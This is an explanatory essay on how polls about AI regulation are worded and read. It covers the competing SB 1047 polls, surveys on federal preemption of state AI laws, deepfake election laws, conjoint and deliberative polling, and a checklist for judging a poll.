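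A year later, the Tech Oversight Project polled the home districts of two members of Congress who were sponsoring a bill to limit state AI laws (*Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws*, 2026). When the White House opposed an AI safety bill in Utah, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, responded with its own survey data on the state's voters (*Voters in the Beehive State Want AI Safeguards*). The survey covered 6,200 people nationally but only a little over 500 in Utah, so the margin of error for the state is at least 4.4 points.

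Journalists can add to the pressure on lawmakers. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* says a survey of political battlegrounds suggests lawmakers will face increasing pressure to back new AI rules. That would follow only if voters cared enough about AI to punish lawmakers who refused.

### One bill, two descriptions

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test whether their models could cause a catastrophe, and to take precautions if so. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, more than the estimated cost of any model known at the time.

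AIPI surveyed 1,000 Californians on July 9 for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). It told respondents that the bill would require companies to "conduct safety tests" and would make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. It also gave them the supporters' argument that future AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and the opponents' argument that the bill would "needlessly create red tape", drive companies out of the state and hit small developers hardest. Of the respondents, 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were not sure.

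A month later the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had a pollster survey 1,005 likely voters. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, prints the full question. The pollster told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules could make California lose investment and jobs. The question included no argument for the bill and no mention of safety tests or catastrophes. In response, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral.

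The question before that one also favored the Chamber's side. Respondents read that AI could create up to 11 million new jobs in California within five years, an increase of roughly 60% over the about 18 million jobs the state had at the time. Then 80% said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead the AI industry. They read about a law that might drive the industry away after answering this question.

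Opinion had no time to change between the two sides' polls. AIPI had polled again on August 4 and 5, and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports 65% support and 25% opposition. The Chamber's poll began four days later and found support 37 points lower. The margin of error on that difference is √(4.9² + 3.1²), or 5.8 points. The samples may have differed in other ways, but differences in how the polls described the bill must account for most of the gap.

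The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the Chamber had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that its question came directly from the bill's text. The fines were in the bill, but a company that can spend $100 million training one model is hardly a small startup. AIPI's question was fairer, though not perfectly neutral. Opponents were presented in it as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which is closer to an insult than an argument, and red tape sounds minor next to biological weapons.

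The American Prospect reports that Politico's California newsletter ran the Chamber's 46% figure before the Chamber had published the full results. For some hours, just before the legislature's final votes, readers could see the figure but not the question respondents had been asked.

### A poll that both sides helped to write

After critics complained about AIPI's earlier polls, its director wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported SB1047 and 25% opposed it. Two other polls came from the bill's backers. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). YouGov conducted the national *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) for Economic Security Project Action,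 whose California branch was another co-sponsor.

| Poll in 2024 | Who answered | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% | Not reported |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 Californians | For and against | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Only against | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 US voters | None against | 78% | 12% |
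| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | For and against | 62% | 25% |

The two polls that included no opposing argument used almost the same description of the bill, and their results differ by one point, although one sampled California and the other the whole country. Support was about 15 points lower when people also read objections, and far lower when they read only the objections.

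The joint poll is the best single estimate because a supporter and a critic of regulation agreed on the wording in advance. But the critic's best argument may not be the one that sways the most voters. The argument against the bill in the joint question was that it could harm open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify, and so concentrate power in a few companies, while the Chamber warned about jobs. A well-funded campaign would probably have used the Chamber's argument, much as opponents of Proposition 37 campaigned on grocery bills, and support might have fallen well below 62%.

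Support was also weaker when people were asked what politicians should do. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, 15% wanted them to vote against it and 38% weren't sure. The poll also found that 52% wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, 14% wanted him to veto it and 34% weren't sure.

Economic Security Project Action reported that 80% of respondents wanted Newsom to sign the bill and 20% wanted him to reject it. Its question had no "not sure" option. In AIPI's poll, 52 of every 66 respondents with an opinion, or 79%, wanted him to sign. The two polls found almost the same balance of opinion, but only AIPI's shows that a third of respondents were unsure.

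Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. We can't tell from the polls how much he weighed public opinion, but AIPI's July survey gives one reason why a politician could disregard it without much electoral risk. Forty-seven percent of respondents said a state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote.

### State laws or one national law

A similar dispute arose in November 2025 over whether Congress should override state AI laws. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, had Morning Consult poll 1,978 registered voters. The resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 71% preferred "a single national development policy" and 29% preferred that the 50 states set their own. That month the Institute for Family Studies asked voters whether Congress should use a defense bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The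 institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% were opposed, 19% were in favor and 24% were unsure.

Both results can be true. If the two samples represent the same voters, at least 28% of voters (71 + 57 − 100) prefer a single national policy and also oppose blocking the states. Someone who wants Congress to write good rules before it blocks the states could consistently hold both views. TechNet didn't tell respondents whether states would lose their laws, and the institute didn't tell them whether any national rules would replace those laws.

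TechNet's question also had no "don't know" option. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no stake in the bill, offered one in February and March 2026 and found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 78% chose the federal government. This supports TechNet's claim that most people with a view prefer national rules, but a third of the public had no view.

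The preference for federal rules may depend on Congress passing some. In the Chamber's California poll, 51% said that AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. A month later, AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive. 47% wanted California to lead, while 34% thought that only the federal government should regulate AI.

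TechNet asked two versions of its own question, separated by about a dozen others, most of which contained arguments for a national standard. Support rose only from 71% to 75%. The summary at the top of TechNet's report gives the 75% without mentioning the arguments. It also reports that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the wording people agreed with was "national security standards", which sounds much more like a job for the federal government.

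Opposition to blocking state laws was at least stable. In June 2025, the Institute for Family Studies had asked 763 voters about an earlier proposal to block them. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* reports that 55% opposed it, 18% favored it and 27% were unsure. The Senate voted down that proposal 99 to 1.

### What legislators believe about their voters

Legislators who distrust sponsored polls may rely on their own sense of what voters want, but that sense is often wrong too. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed 3,765 American politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared their guesses with their constituents' actual views on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more so than Democrats.

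The nine issues did not include AI. If the same bias applies to it, legislators will underestimate how many of their voters want AI companies regulated. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* reports that later research found less evidence of a general conservative bias, and that elites tended to assume the public agreed with them, whatever they believed. If so, legislators would tend to think that voters share their own view of AI regulation, whether they support or oppose it.

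This makes officials' own opinions on AI more important. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and towns in the spring of 2022 and about 500 again a year later. The share who thought AI should be regulated rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. With samples of that size, the margin of error on the overall change is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the rise. ChatGPT and other AI products came out between the two surveys, and the surveys can't separate their effects.

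Fifty-two percent of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Fifty-seven percent thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, but by 2026 towns and counties across the country were deciding whether to allow AI data centers.

An imperfect poll can still be useful to people in this position. In Pew's test against known benchmarks, opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average. A legislator whose guess is off by 15 points would do better to trust such a poll, as long as the question is fair. The SB 1047 polls show that an unfair question can produce a much larger error.

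### Acting on a forecast about deepfakes

State legislators acted on a prediction when they passed laws on election deepfakes. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that fear of deception led lawmakers in 20 states to restrict AI in election communications by the 2024 vote. After the election, it called on states to re-evaluate those restrictions. It judged that AI's effect had been minimal and gave three reasons: months of warnings had prepared the public, people could still detect the fakes, and Trump's win was clear enough to leave little room for disputes over the count.

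Even if R Street is right about why 2024 went well, those reasons don't make a strong case for repeal, because the same conditions may not hold next time. Fakes are likely to become harder to detect, the public may grow less alert, and some future election will be close. R Street's reasons better support measuring what the laws do, which it also wants.

Courts have objected to the laws for other reasons. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it violated freedom of speech and the other because federal law shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. In September 2026 another federal judge ruled against a Montana law that requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content (MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026)).

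The Montana case shows how broadly such a law can apply. A political committee sent flyers with altered photographs of candidates, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates filed complaints. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that the judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the law was not narrowly tailored to it. The ruling is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

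Supporters of the laws can argue that the 2026 midterms proved them right, because campaigns paid for AI ads that showed opponents saying things they had never said. Legislators who voted for a law in 2023 because they expected such ads were right, but there is still no good evidence that deepfakes would decide elections, as others may have feared. Because the ads ran despite the laws, they are better evidence that campaigns would misuse AI than that the laws prevent it.

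The case for a deepfake law depends largely on its purpose. The lack of any measured effect on election results counts against a law meant to stop deepfakes from changing them, but a law meant to let voters know when a picture of a candidate is fabricated can be justified even if no fake ever changes a result. Polls that ask only whether people fear deepfakes don't distinguish between these purposes.

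### Conjoint experiments

Ordinary polls let people support safety, innovation and national control all at once. A conjoint experiment makes them trade these goals off by choosing between packages of policies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report one they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

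The researchers varied three features of an AI regulation. It could put innovation or safety first, leave control to governments or technology companies, and apply nationally or internationally, which makes eight possible regulations. Each person read a balanced introduction to AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, then saw two of these regulations side by side and chose one. The researchers repeated this for the other two areas. Because the features varied at random, the other two features balance out when we compare all regulations that put safety first with all those that put innovation first.

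People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps in favor of government control and international rules were only about 3 points each.

Twelve points understates the preference a little. Since people always chose one of two regulations, the average regulation won 50% of the time, so those with safety first won about 56%. But if the features were drawn independently, the two regulations had the same aim in half the pairs, and safety could only win 50% of the time in those. If q is the share choosing safety when the two aims differed, then

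0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × q = 56%

and q is 62%. That is a clear majority, but a much smaller one than the 86% who told Quinnipiac that they favored safety standards even if they slowed development. Careless answers also pull a conjoint result toward 50%, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger.

The preference for safety was clear in six of the seven countries. In China, the result pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Americans preferred government control to control by companies and had no clear preference between national and international rules. An average that shows no clear preference can hide disagreement between groups. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while a similar share of Republicans wanted it to act independently.

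Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current approaches to AI governance are often out of step with what the public wants. Their evidence supports this for safety but is much weaker for international rules, where the overall gap was about 3 points and neither American nor Chinese respondents shared the preference for them. The experiment also didn't tell people how much innovation they would lose or how much safer they would be.

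### Questions with a price

A pollster can add the missing amounts by estimating what people would realistically give up under the policy, in units they understand, such as dollars a month or a delay to a new medicine. The pollster then runs a split ballot in which each group sees a different amount and one group sees none. Suppose support for a safety law is 80% when no amount is shown, 65% at $5 a month and 45% at $20. A legislator would then know that a majority accepts $5 but not $20, which the 80% alone wouldn't show.

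AIPI's July survey gives a rough idea of how much objections reduce support, because the same people answered both questions. Seventy-four percent supported requiring safety measures for advanced AI when the question mentioned no drawbacks, while 59% supported the whole bill after reading the arguments on both sides. The bill contained other provisions, so the objections may not explain the whole 15-point difference.

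The Chamber's poll was unfair because it mentioned only costs and exaggerated who would pay them. A poll question that names a cost should also name the benefit, and the cost figure should come from a source that both sides accept.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll measures what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Researchers recruit a random or otherwise representative sample, give participants a questionnaire about their opinions, and send them briefing materials that experts from different sides have checked. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question a panel of experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. In the best designs, a control group answers both times without joining the discussions, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

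In 2023 Meta and Stanford University held such an event on AI chatbots, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, majorities in each country accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know they are dealing with AI. An ordinary poll asking whether people approve of human-like chatbots would probably have missed that condition, which is the most useful part of the answer for anyone drafting a rule.

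Stanford ran the discussions, but Meta chose the subject and makes chatbots, which is a reason for caution. People willing to give up hours for a discussion may also differ from everyone else. A legislator who follows the result will still have to face voters who never read the briefing.

### Whether uninformed opinions should count

There are fairly strong reasons to discount public opinion on AI. Most Americans said that AI fakes were likely to affect the outcome of the 2024 election, and the public has expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. Many people have no opinion on a bill until a pollster describes it, and depending on the description, a majority can support it or a plurality can oppose it. A legislator who follows such answers may therefore be following the views of whoever paid for the poll.

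The other side can accept all of this and reply that policy also depends on values. Someone who can't explain how a language model works can still judge whether a company should be allowed to impose a risk on her without her consent. Engineers have no special expertise on that question. Many officials also feel poorly informed about AI, and nobody suggests they should lose their votes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that if only the most knowledgeable people take part in the debate, those who see the most risk may have little influence. They also surveyed 425 graduate students who had just taken an AI course, and found them more supportive than the public of using AI but no more supportive of regulating it.

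Values and forecasts are hard to separate in practice. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier more strongly prefer safety to innovation. People's stated priorities therefore depend partly on their forecasts, and may be wrong if those forecasts are wrong. A poll could reduce this problem by telling all respondents to assume the same level of risk and asking what they would give up to lower it.

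It seems right to give the public's answers the most weight on who should bear a risk and who should control it, and the least weight on how likely something is or how a law should work. Even then, polls have a modest role. Tahaei and colleagues cite a well-known ranking of eight levels of citizen participation, which places surveys at the fourth level, "consultation". Respondents give their opinion but have no say in the questions or in what happens next.

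### A checklist for reading a poll

In October 2026, many news outlets reported AP-NORC's finding that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (e.g., Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The table applies seven checks to that figure.

| Check | AP-NORC's 64% |
|---|---|
| Who paid for the poll, and would they have published the opposite result? | A news agency and a research organization, which probably would have |
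| Who answered, and how did the pollster find them? | 2,140 adults; AP-NORC usually draws its samples at random from NORC's panel |
| What were the exact question and answer options? | Too fast, too slow or about right; only 1% gave none of these, so some people who weren't sure probably picked one |
| Do other pollsters find the same? | Three polls with similar options found 60% to 65%, but others found 50% and 71% |
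| Could the week's news explain it? | Probably not, since Pew found 63% in February |
| Did people have to give anything up? | No |
| Is it a feeling, a forecast or a demand? | A judgment about pace, which isn't a demand for any particular law |

Bull's headline passes these checks because it says only that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. A senator could repeat it in a speech without misleading anyone. To say that voters support her bill, she would need a poll that described the bill in words its opponents accept, included a realistic cost and offered "not sure" as an answer.
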